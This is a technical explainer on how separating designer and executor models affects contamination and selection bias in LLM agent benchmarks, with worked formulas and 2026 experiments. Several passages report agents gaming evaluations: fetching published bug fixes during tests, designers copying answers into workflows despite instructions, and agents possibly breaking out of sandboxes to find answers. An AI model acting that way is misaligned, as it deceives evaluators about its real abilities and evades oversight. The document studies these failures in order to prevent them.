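# Separating designer and executor models to avoid benchmark contamination in LLM agent evaluations

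## What designers, executors and data splits are

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps. The model calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reads the results before choosing the next step. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with known answers or automatic tests. People still write most of the code around the model by hand, but since 2024 some researchers have given that job to a second language model, the designer, which writes and revises the agent system. The executor is the model that runs the finished system on each task and produces the answer. Papers also call the designer a planner, meta-agent, optimizer or proposer.

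Having two models makes a benchmark score harder to interpret. A higher score after a redesign may mean that the design is better, or that information about the test answers reached the designer, the executor or the design. Telling these apart requires knowing which model read which tasks, and when.

### Workflows, harnesses and why the same model scores differently

A design usually takes one of two forms. One is a workflow, a graph of model calls and tool calls that a program runs in a set order that the executor can't change. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) shows one that a designer produced for MATH, a set of competition problems. One call writes and runs Python code, a second turns the output into a written solution, and three more solve the problem in prose. A final step picks one of the four candidates.

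A harness controls what surrounds the model and lets the model choose the order of steps. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses the word for everything around the model in a coding agent: its standing instructions, the tools it can call, how their output is returned, and the trimming of conversations that grow too long. Many papers call this a "scaffold". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choices in building one, such as what text enters the prompt, how the program parses the reply, what happens after a failed tool call and when the run stops. All of these affect the score, which leaderboards then credit to the model.

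An agent's design can have a large effect on its score. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) ran GPT-3.5 on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school maths problems. With the same weights, the model got 28.0% right when simply told to reason before answering and 53.4% right with the best design from their search.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) traced one such improvement to a single retrieval step. A question in HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several documents, required identifying the producer of the film *Blow Out*, George Litto. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never retrieved the abstract on Litto in 128 attempts. The revised harness instead searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the abstract in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

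Most gains are less dramatic than that. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the revised harness in the same study raised single-attempt accuracy by 25.14 points. Of these, 21.02 points came from cases the model had already solved at least once in 64 tries under the old harness, so the new design mostly made the model succeed more often on cases it could already solve.

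Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and argue that harness choice often outweighs model choice on long tasks. Liu and Han are more sceptical and have the better control, because they reran each model in an unchanged harness to measure how far scores drift without a swap. Across seven models and three commercial-grade harnesses, no harness led consistently. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed 13% of outcomes at the median, the same as rerunning the original harness. Particular pairings did show real effects. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a range of model effects 5.2 times the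 range of harness effects across benchmarks, which also suggests that the model matters more.

Small samples make this worse. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average reward by 0.267 on 15 customer-service tasks, but trial-to-trial noise was 0.133. So a design's effect depends on the executor it is paired with, and a gain of a few points from a single run is weak evidence that the design helps.

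### The design loop

Imagine a benchmark of 100 maths questions. The experimenters let the designer practise on tasks 1 to 20, which form the search set. Most systems then follow a cycle that El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, call sample, evaluate, iterate:

1. The designer reads a description of the benchmark along with earlier designs and their scores, and writes a new design, usually as code.
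2. The executor runs this design on the 20 search tasks.
3. A scoring program checks the answers against the key. Many systems also save traces, which are logs of the prompts, tool calls and outputs along the way.
4. Scores, and sometimes traces, go back to the designer, which revises the design or writes another.

ADAS (automated design of agentic systems) was an early version of this loop. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the designer and GPT-3.5 as the executor, and ran the loop for 25 rounds on visual puzzles and 30 on other benchmarks. Each new agent went into an archive that the designer read before writing the next one. They chose the weaker executor to save money, and they did not describe the separation as a guard against contamination.

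AFlow followed two months later with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the designer. It stores its workflows in a tree, picks a promising one with some randomness, prompts the designer to make a single change, and runs the new workflow five times on the search tasks. After at most 20 rounds, it returns the best workflow. Zhang and colleagues used four executors: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the executor, it was also the designer, so not all of AFlow's results come from separate models.

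El and colleagues tested whether the designer learns from each round by changing which earlier designs it could read, using four benchmarks. When it read every previous design, as in ADAS, the chosen agents averaged 52.2 on unseen questions. When it read only the starting library and none of its own earlier designs, they averaged 55.9. The loop can evidently produce good designs by repeated sampling alone, though each condition had only three runs.

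### What the designer reads

Systems that share this loop differ widely in how much of the search set the designer reads. The ADAS designer is among those that read the least, seeing only the code of past agents, their overall scores and a short description of the benchmark with an example question. Even so, the description for MGSM includes the answer to its example question (348), next to the label "Not Given".

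AFlow's designer also receives logs that pair the executor's predictions with the expected output. OneFlow is a successor described in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026). Its designer, Claude 4 Sonnet, receives a sample of the questions that the executor, usually GPT-4o-mini, answered wrongly, along with the executor's reasoning and the correct answers. Under its prompt, the designer "cannot hardcode the answer" and should supply principles instead, but it has the answers and can fail to follow this instruction.

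Designers have the most access when they can read a whole file system. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the designer is a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that can open the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. It never received test-set results. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a version in which the designer can also open the search-set file. In *HERO* (2026), the experimenters ran the Meta-Harness method with GPT-5 as the designer and kept evaluation examples and reference labels from it. Experimenters using nearly the same method can therefore give the designer different access.

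More detailed feedback can help a designer produce better candidates. Lee and colleagues compared levels of access on text classification. The candidates' median accuracy was 34.6% when the designer got only code and scores, 34.9% when it also got written summaries, and 50.0% when it had access to the raw traces. Raw traces are also the feedback most likely to contain questions and answers. Giving the designer any of this feedback is acceptable as long as it comes only from search tasks.

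### One design per benchmark or one per question

*From Search to Synthesis* (Luo, Qin et al., 2026) divides design systems by what a single design covers. ADAS and AFlow are task-level, meaning they search for one workflow and use it for every question in the benchmark. ScoreFlow and FlowReasoner, both from 2025, are instance-level, meaning they write a new workflow for each question when it arrives.

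Whether a designer works per benchmark or per question matters for contamination. Suppose 60 of the 100 maths questions are for testing. A per-benchmark designer finishes before the test begins and doesn't need to read any of the 60. A per-question designer has to read all of them, so it can solve a question while planning and put all or most of the answer into the workflow, leaving the executor little to do but repeat it. Although no answer key has leaked, the score then measures the designer's mathematics as well as the quality of its workflows, and it would be a mistake to call it the executor's score. If the designer memorised the question during training, it can pass the memorised answer to the executor in the same way.

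Luo and colleagues built a third kind of system, MetaFlow. They trained an 8-billion-parameter designer to write one workflow for a whole benchmark in a single pass, from a description of the task and a list of permitted operations. Search happened only during training, when the designer was rewarded according to how well its workflows solved sample problems, so those problems must be kept separate from the test set, just as a search set must.

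### Search, validation and held-out test sets

The 100-task benchmark can now have its full division:

| Tasks | Set | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Search set | The designer may use scores and traces from these tasks to improve a design |
| 21–40 | Validation set | The experimenters use these to choose among finished designs |
| 41–100 | Held-out test set | The chosen design runs on these for the final score |

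Tasks 1 to 40 make up the designated split, the part of the benchmark that its makers or the experimenters set aside for development. The held-out tasks are not used for training, search or selection.

A separate test set is necessary even when nobody cheats and no model has memorised anything. Suppose the designer writes 20 designs, each with a 60% chance of solving any given task. On 20 search tasks, a typical design solves 12, but if the designs' luck is independent, the luckiest will solve about 16 on average. Reporting its search score would overstate its success rate as 80%. On the 60 held-out tasks, the same design should solve about 36, or 60%. Choosing the design on the validation set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the winner there may also have been lucky.

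In one of El and colleagues' conditions, the best agents for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, averaged 76.6% on the questions used for the search and 65.8% on separate ones. On DROP, a reading test, the two figures were 74.4 and 73.2. Differences in difficulty between the samples may explain part of the MMLU gap, but the first figure alone would have misled readers.

The names papers give these splits can be misleading. ADAS and AFlow use scores on their "validation set" to steer the designer, so it is a search set as defined above. El and colleagues call their search set the training set. AFlow assigns 20% of each dataset to search and 80% to testing, then narrows the 20% to the problems on which a blank workflow's scores vary most. ADAS used 128 search and 800 test questions for most benchmarks, but only 20 and 60 for its visual puzzles. Kim and colleagues use the terms in their usual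 sense. They chose the harness by validation performance and compared it with the original on a common test set.

A test set can also stop being a held-out set partway through a study, once its results are used to select agents. Hu and colleagues picked the three puzzle-solving agents with the best test accuracy to move to other models, so for that comparison the 60 test puzzles had already served as a validation set.

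Contamination means that information about test answers reaches the system by a route other than the ability being measured, which makes it a different fault from lucky selection. For task 73 in the maths benchmark, the executor may have memorised the answer from training data, or the designer may have memorised it and written it into the workflow. An agent with web access may also look the answer up during the test. In early runs by Liu and Han with the web available, the agent fetched the published fix for the bug it was meant to repair in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, so they discarded those runs and cut off network access. The routes fall into five types, and using separate models for design and execution affects them differently.

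Copied answers contaminate a score only if the score includes the tasks they came from. Suppose the designer copies the answers to search tasks 1 to 20 into a workflow whose executor can otherwise solve 60% of questions. The copied answers don't help on tasks 41 to 100, so the score there stays near 60%. If the experimenters instead report a score over all 100 tasks, the workflow gets all 20 search tasks right and about 48 of the other 80, for 68%. The extra 8 points are contamination, because the search tasks have been used as test tasks. A workflow can also overfit without copied answers. For example, if the 20 search tasks happen to have whole-number answers, a workflow that always rounds to whole numbers scores higher on them but fails held-out questions whose answers are fractions.

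## Which leaks separation closes in theory

A formula for the score shows where answers can get in. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSteer*, built a system in which one model designs a workflow for each question and a separate model runs it. In slightly simplified form, with *q* for a test question, *G* for the design and *M* for the executor:

answer = Execute(*G*, *q*, *M*)

score = average over all test questions of E[*R*(answer)]

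*R* is the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, used because both models can respond differently from one run to the next. *M* includes the executor's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *G* depends on the designer's weights, the search set and, when the designer works on each question separately, *q*. Execute includes any files and tools the executor can access while it works.

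Answers can therefore enter by five routes:

- The designer may have met the benchmark in training and write remembered answers into the design.
- The executor may have memorised answers in its own training.
- The designer may copy answers from the search set.
- The designer may see a test question and solve it before the executor starts.
- The executor may find answers during the test run, in its files or online.

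FlowSteer's designer works on each question separately, so it could write a finished answer into the prompt for one of the steps. Its instructions tell it to focus on the next edit, "not solving the whole problem yourself". That makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types according to the remedy that each one defeats.

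Direct contamination, the familiar kind, occurs when the training data contains the test item itself, in any wording. Keeping the items private prevents it. Filtering the training data for matching strings of words is less reliable because it misses reworded items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

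A private test set does not prevent derivative contamination. The items stay secret, but the documents they are based on are public, as when someone writes a private genomics benchmark from published case reports. The remedy is to track where each item comes from and to write questions that no single source answers.

That tracking does not catch temporal contamination. Suppose a model must predict which gene causes a disease, using only evidence from before the link was discovered. None of the question's sources is contaminated, but a model trained on data from after the discovery can recall the answer. Questions whose answers nobody knew at the model's training cutoff avoid this problem.

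A new question can still suffer from distributional contamination if it follows a template so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning. Evaluators can test for this by renaming the people in a word problem, changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant clause, then checking whether the score drops.

None of these remedies prevents acquired contamination, because the agent gets the answer during the test. The answer may be in the test environment, for example in a version history that contains the bug fix. The agent may also find it on the web, or break out of its sandbox to reach it. Isolation and transcript review deal with the first two cases. For breakouts, Angulo and colleagues say that evaluators can only monitor the boundary and detect the failure. They don't count telling the agent not to look for answers as a control, since that works only if the agent obeys.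 The same objection applies to FlowSteer's prompt.

A private test set therefore stops only one of the five types. A designated split of a public benchmark is even weaker, because anyone training a model may have used both parts.

### What separate models and a split can close

The four types of contamination that come from training data can enter through either model's weights, and acquired contamination enters during the test run. Copied search-set answers are harder to classify because they reach the design through the search loop, not through training. Angulo and colleagues count contamination as direct if holding out the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. Copied answers meet this criterion, so they count as direct contamination.

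Whether a designer that solves the test question contaminates the score depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The designer's own problem-solving is a leak if the claim is that good workflows let the executor solve 70% of the questions, but not if the claim is that the two models together solve 70%.

| Route | Types it can carry | Do two different models help? | Does a designated split help? |
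|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's weights | Direct, derivative, temporal, distributional | No, the designer can write what it knows into the design | No, the training data may include both parts |
| Executor's weights | Direct, derivative, temporal, distributional | No, though keeping the executor fixed makes comparisons fairer | No, for the same reason |
| Search set | Direct | No, any designer can copy answers | Yes, if the score covers only held-out tasks |
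| Test question shown to the designer | Depends on the claim | No, either model may have done the solving | No, the designer works on test questions |
| Test run | Acquired | No, the executor can still look answers up | No, this needs isolation |

Using two different models doesn't close either of the weight routes, because a clean model can't make up for a contaminated one. Suppose a benchmark came out in June, the executor's training data ends in March and the designer's ends in September. The executor can't have memorised the benchmark, but the designer may have, and it can write what it memorised into the design. The system's effective cutoff is therefore the later of the two. Both models need to be clean, and choosing them from different developers doesn't guarantee that, since both may have trained on the same web pages.

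A designer with web access can also fetch test answers before the test run begins. Cutting off the executor's network access doesn't prevent this, so the isolation has to cover the design phase as well.

A designated split closes the search-set route if the final score excludes the search tasks and closely related tasks stay on the same side. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) wrote their questions from articles and kept each topic in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise, a fact copied from one question could answer another about the same article.

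In one setting of *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately let the sets overlap. Their agent answers each test question, then uses it to update its notes before moving to the next. A question can't leak its own answer this way, but it can help with a similar one later. The result measures learning during the test, so it isn't comparable with the score of a design that stays fixed throughout.

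### A fixed executor can still recall more

Keeping the executor fixed is good practice because if the design and the executor change together, nobody can tell which one raised the score. With the same executor before and after, the difference must come from the design, apart from noise. Memorised answers cancel out in this comparison only if both designs elicit the same number of them, which using the same weights does not guarantee.

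Suppose an executor has memorised the answers to 20 of 100 tasks. Run on its own, it recalls 10 of them and gets the other 10 wrong. It always solves 40 of the remaining 80 tasks and never solves the other 40, so its score is 50.

Now a designer adds retries. The executor answers each question several times and a checking step picks the best attempt. An answer the executor remembers only some of the time is more likely to turn up at least once, so the executor now recalls 18 of the 20 answers. It still solves 40 of the other 80 tasks, so the score rises from 50 to 58 with no better reasoning.

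In general, let *m* be the share of tasks that the executor has memorised, *r* its success rate on those tasks and *s* its success rate on the rest:

score = *m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

This is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.50 before the redesign and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 afterwards. Keeping the executor the same keeps *m* constant, but the design can change *r* and *s*. Only a rise in *s* reflects an improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

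A designated split doesn't reveal the problem either, because the executor learned the memorised answers before anyone divided the benchmark. If 12 of 60 held-out tasks are among the memorised ones, the held-out score also rises from 50% to about 58%. To detect the memorisation, the experimenters would have to score those tasks separately or rewrite them so that the old answers no longer work.

In the LawBench result of Kim and colleagues, most of the gain came from cases that the model had already solved at least once in 64 tries. Either more reliable reasoning or more reliable recall would produce that pattern. Training the designer doesn't remove the ambiguity. In FlowSteer, the executor affects the designer's training only through the reward, so a workflow that helps the executor recall an answer gets as much reward as one that helps it work the answer out.

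A fair baseline can catch part of this. In *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) recommend tuning the baseline with the same effort as the new method. For methods that tune settings automatically, they suggest comparing against random search with 2, 4 or 10 times the resources. The equivalent here is to let the original agent answer as many times as the redesigned one and apply the same check. In the example above, the original agent would then also recall about 18 answers, and the 8-point advantage would disappear. The comparison would show that the new design adds nothing beyond extra attempts, though not that the answers were memorised.

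Even an uncontaminated gain with a fixed executor shows only that the design helped that executor, since a design's effect depends on the model executing it. *Code-to-Harness* (2026) makes the same point about harnesses that consist only of written instructions.

### The case for one model in every role

Some researchers deliberately use the same model for both roles. *Agentic Context Engineering* describes ACE, a system that builds a long set of notes for an agent to consult. A Generator attempts the tasks, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and a Curator adds them to the notes. In the terms used here, the Generator is the executor, and the other two share the designer's job. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three to prevent "knowledge transfer from a stronger Reflector or Curator to a weaker Generator".

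They chose this for fairness and did not present it as a guard against contamination. Suppose a strong designer writes a formula into the notes that the weaker executor didn't know. The executor's score goes up, which is fine if the goal is the best system. But a paper that used the higher score to show that its method of building notes works would be attributing the designer's mathematical knowledge to the method. If the designer has memorised the benchmark, it can pass on the answers in the same way, and the transfer is then also contamination.

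Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a transfer in *Simplicity is Enough*. They built ReAPO, a designer that rewrites an agent's prompts after reading its failures, and then tested it with only the overall score as feedback. The executor was always GPT-4.1 Mini. When GPT-4.1 Mini was also the designer, hiding the failures cut the HotpotQA score from 68.5% to 39.3%, because the designer fell back on the original prompt. With GPT-5 as the designer, the score fell only from 68.2% to 66.8%, so GPT-5 could write a good prompt for the benchmark almost without feedback.

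Dumitrescu and colleagues then repeated the test on business tasks with GPT-5 as the designer. Hiding the failures lowered scores by less than a point on database queries and product questions, which are common kinds of task, but by 7.6 points on looking up insurance claims and 35.0 on scheduling meetings. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 had absorbed the patterns of public benchmarks and passed them to the weaker model.

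The evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits a milder one. GPT-5 may know how to write instructions for searching across several documents, while no designer can guess a company's scheduling rules without seeing examples. Neither explanation requires GPT-5 to have memorised any HotpotQA answers. Dumitrescu and colleagues also report that the chosen prompts contain reusable procedures rather than answers to particular questions, so any contamination looks distributional.

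*SkillOpt* (2026) gives a better idea of how much a strong designer adds. Its system writes a document of advice for an agent. The paper compares GPT-5.5 as the designer with a designer that is the same model as the executor, keeping the rest of the loop the same. Across four comparisons, the matched designer achieved 56–74% of the stronger designer's gain, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on a stronger model. The rest may come from knowledge that GPT-5.5 passed on or from its being better at diagnosing failures, and the comparison can't separate the two.

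Using the same model as designer and executor rules out gains from a stronger designer, but not gains from memorised answers. When Dumitrescu and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 63.0% to 72.0%. The problems were public before Qwen3.5 came out, so the designer's prompt could have raised the score by helping the model recall solutions instead of improving its reasoning.

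Moving a finished design to another executor doesn't rule out contamination either, because an answer written into a harness would help any executor able to read it. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was both designer and executor during development, and the researchers then ran the harness with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks, Haiku scored 35.6% with the new harness and 30.0% with the default one. The improvement evidently wasn't specific to Opus, but this is also the situation that ACE's makers wanted to avoid, in which a stronger model's text helps a weaker model.

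The choice between one model and two therefore depends on the experiment's purpose. Using one model in every role gives a cleaner test of a design method, because the designer can't pass on knowledge that the executor lacks. Using two models may produce a better or cheaper system. Running both versions, as *SkillOpt* does, at least puts an upper limit on how much of the gain could come from the stronger model's knowledge. All of these arrangements still require uncontaminated test questions.

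### How much picking the best design inflates a score

The earlier example of 20 designs showed that the best of several scores is partly luck, even when no answers leak. Suppose a designer writes five designs, each with a 70% chance of solving any task, and the experimenters run all five on the same 89 tasks and report the best result.

The size of the bias follows from the noise in a single score. With pass rate *p* and *n* tasks, the standard deviation of a measured pass rate is:

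√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/89) ≈ 0.0486, or 4.86 points

The errors roughly follow a bell curve. The highest of *K* independent draws from a bell curve lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20. The expected overstatement is therefore 1.16 × 4.86, or about 5.6 points, for five designs and about 9 points for 20. The same calculation gives the luckiest design's score of 16 tasks out of 20 in the earlier example.

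Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and it affects any contest where people pick the top score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates it for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. In the simulation, testing 20 variants in private and publishing only the best raised the expected top score by about 50 points.

For five designs on 89 tasks, 5.6 points is close to the most that luck alone will add on average. One reason the real figure is usually lower is that some designs really are better than others, so the winner partly deserves its place. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that allows for this. Leaving out a term for errors that all the candidates share, it is:

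overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If all the designs are equally good, *h*² is zero and the formula gives the 5.6 points above. If real differences add as much variance as noise does, *h*² is one half, σ grows to 6.87 points, and the expected overstatement is about 4.0 points.

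The bias also shrinks when the candidates are alike. Designers often produce five variations on one idea, which tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so an easy batch of tasks raises all five scores together and gives none an advantage. If λ is the correlation between the candidates' errors, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − λ), a correction that also appears in *Decision System Engineering* (2026). A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, from 5.6 points to 2.8.

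Differences in difficulty between tasks have a similar effect. The calculation above assumes that the executor has a 70% chance of solving each task, but on a real benchmark it may nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. Suppose it always solves 55 of the 89, never solves 20 and has an even chance on the other 14. The average is still about 70%, but only the results on those 14 tasks vary by chance. The standard deviation falls to 2.1 points and the bias for five designs to about 2.4.

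Some design loops have a larger bias because they keep a change only when it appears to beat the current design. If most changes are harmful, most of those that pass will be harmful changes that scored well by chance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* works out a case in which a change lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the noise. If the loop accepts the change, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. With a noise standard deviation of 4.86 points, that is about 7.4 points for a single candidate.

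These formulas don't depend on which model wrote the designs, so using a separate designer doesn't reduce selection bias. Testing on fresh tasks removes it, because luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. Lumer and colleagues found a gain of 0.202 on their validation set and 0.079 on held-out topics. They attributed the gap mainly to selection under a noisy judge, not to the training answers that the designer had copied into the prompt. Dumitrescu and colleagues choose the best prompt by its training score but report its score on a separate test set, so luck in the training score doesn't inflate the reported result.

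Holding out tasks makes the reported score less precise on a small benchmark. If the experimenters reserve 44 of the 89 tasks for the final test, the standard deviation of the score rises from 4.9 to 6.9 points, but the score is now right on average instead of too high.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes nested cross-validation, a standard way to use a small dataset more fully. The experimenters divide the tasks into several parts, choose a design using all but one, and score it on the remaining part. They repeat this until every part has served as the test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a related method that repeats the choice and the scoring over many splits. For agent design, this means running the search many times, which takes a lot of compute. Each run may also choose a different design, so the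 average measures how well the whole procedure works rather than how good any one design is.

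## Experiments that test designs on unseen tasks

Several experiments in 2026 measured how much of a redesign's gain carries over to tasks the designer never practised on. Most respond to Meta-Harness, a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 revises a harness after reading records of earlier attempts. The Meta-Harness paper had reported its coding result on the same tasks used for the search.

### How Meta-Harness searched and what it scored

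A run follows the usual design loop, starting from a few existing harnesses. The designer searches the saved records with ordinary command-line tools, works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes new ones, each a single Python file. Only files that pass a quick check are run on the search tasks. The designer can build on any earlier harness. A typical run covers about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses.

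Lee and colleagues used this loop on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks, such as building a compiler or recovering a damaged database, that an agent completes by typing commands. They started from two open harnesses written by people, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. In the run they describe, the designer's first six attempts scored below Terminus-KIRA. Most of these had changed the prompt or the rules for finishing a task. In the seventh, the designer left those alone and added a single step that lists the machine's files, programming languages and package managers before the executor's first turn. This attempt produced the best harness of the run.

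With Claude Opus 4.6 as the executor, the final harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. ForgeCode scored higher, at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result from its public code. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the final harness scored 37.6%, and the next best, Goose, scored 35.5%.

The search and the final scoring used the same 89 tasks. The lead over Terminus-KIRA is one or two tasks, which is less than the 5.6 points that luck alone can add when experimenters pick the best of five designs on a benchmark this size.

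Lee and colleagues defend their choice by calling the benchmark a "discovery problem", where the aim is to find a harness that does well on a hard and openly contested set of tasks. They point out that other teams also tune their harnesses to these tasks, and that the benchmark is so small and expensive to run that setting tasks aside would weaken the search. They also checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks.

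This is a reasonable defence of a leaderboard entry, since the rival harnesses had a similar advantage. But the experiment can't establish the wider claim that the new harness makes an executor better at command-line work. That claim may still be true, because listing what is installed would probably help on any unfamiliar machine.

Lee and colleagues did hold out tasks in their other experiments. In one, the designer used 250 olympiad maths problems to search for a better way of looking up similar solved problems, and wrote 109 candidate harnesses. The winner raised accuracy on 200 different problems from 34.1% to 38.8%, averaged over five executors. They call all five executors held-out, but they had used one, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the winner. A standard keyword search reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from looking up solved problems at all. In another experiment, a harness for sorting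 text into categories averaged 73.1% on nine datasets not used in the search, against 70.2% for ACE, the note-building system. Both designs worked on unseen tasks, but they beat the best existing method by only one to three points.

### The same coding benchmark with tasks held out

Four months later, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the test on unseen tasks that had been missing for Terminal-Bench. They used version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, and a different design loop called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). In AHE, a model reports why each attempt succeeded or failed, and the designer uses these reports to revise the prompts, tools and memory. Wang and colleagues switched off the original AHE's agent that fetches harnesses from outside sources, because other people had already tuned those harnesses to the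 test tasks.

The designer practised on 45 tasks. Wang and colleagues then chose the best harness on 10 validation tasks and tested it on the other 34. They repeated this with three models, each serving as both designer and executor. The starting harness offered only a command-line tool.

| Model | Starting harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
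| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help, as the revised harness then scored 63.0%.

Each score averages only two runs on 34 tasks, so one attempt changes the score by about 1.5 points. The experiment could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points, but it makes a large gain unlikely.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to severe overfitting, but their figures do not support so strong a claim. When they used all 89 tasks for both the search and the scoring, the revised harness raised the average single-attempt score only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Because the gain was just 2.1 points even on tasks used in the search, there was little improvement to lose on new tasks. A simpler explanation is that this loop barely improved the harness.

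### More attempts at the same cost

A five-round design loop attempts every search task five times, so a fair baseline also needs five attempts per task. Wang and colleagues therefore compared four methods that each made five attempts per task. Two kept the starting harness, with the model either making five separate attempts or repeatedly revising its previous one. The other two revised the harness after each attempt, using either one shared harness for all the tasks or a separate harness for each task.

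They did this first without test results, so the model had to judge its own work. They then repeated it with the benchmark's own tests, which gave feedback after each attempt and identified any correct answer. The scores below are averages over the three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising the previous attempt | 69.3% | 87.1% |
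| Revising one shared harness | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising a harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting harness scored about 68%. Without tests, revising the shared harness was slightly worse than leaving it unchanged, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. In both columns, five separate attempts beat the shared harness, the only one of the four methods meant to produce a reusable design.

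Wang and colleagues also compare the 82.0% for separate attempts with 69.7% for a single attempt with the shared harness. The comparison is uneven because the first figure uses the tests to pick the best of five answers, while the second comes from only one answer. The gap is 3 points in a like-for-like comparison.

The changes made for individual tasks help explain why redesign added so little. Many recorded a fix for one task, such as which version of the Coq proof assistant to install before building a compiler. Such notes save time on tasks the model could already solve, but they rarely helped with the hardest ones, where the model lacked the necessary knowledge or hit limits that no harness could change.

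### Games where redesign helped

Terminal-Bench may leave little for a harness to improve. Wang and colleagues note that most of the tasks current models can solve need only a command line and a short prompt, and that developers may already have trained their models for this benchmark. They therefore turned to long games with unfamiliar rules.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with a person. Wang and colleagues gave the agent 2,000 actions per game on the 25 public games. They compared a fixed harness with one that let the agent change its memory, write tools and add instructions for itself while it played. Allowing these changes raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2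 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

Tools account for much of this. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its memory, it cleared one of six levels and was still stuck on the second after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

The gains were smaller on five games from EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks with frequent feedback. Over 12 hours of play, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 54.7 with a changing harness and 48.3 with a fixed one, while GPT-5.4 averaged 49.8 and 45.9.

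In these experiments the agent changes its harness during the same game that produces its score, so the gains measure learning within a game. This is legitimate, since any player may learn from the game's feedback, and both conditions had the same budget. Nobody tested the finished harnesses on new games, so the results don't conflict with the flat scores on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks.

### Dividing a gain into its sources

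A held-out score shows whether a gain carries over without showing what produced it. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, try to divide the gain into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder that may be a real improvement. They do this by scoring two additional harnesses:

- The scaled baseline is the starting harness with as much computation as the new one uses. If the new harness makes ten model calls per task, the baseline may run ten times and take a majority vote.
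- The neutralised harness is the new harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled and everything else left in place.

The three parts are then:

overfitting = new harness − neutralised harness

extra computation = scaled baseline − starting harness

remainder = neutralised harness − scaled baseline

Suppose a redesigned harness raises a score from 40 to 70. The old harness scores 46 when given the same amount of computation as the new one, and the new harness scores 55 when its shortcuts are disabled. Extra computation then accounts for 6 of the 30 points gained and overfitting for 15, leaving a remainder of 9.

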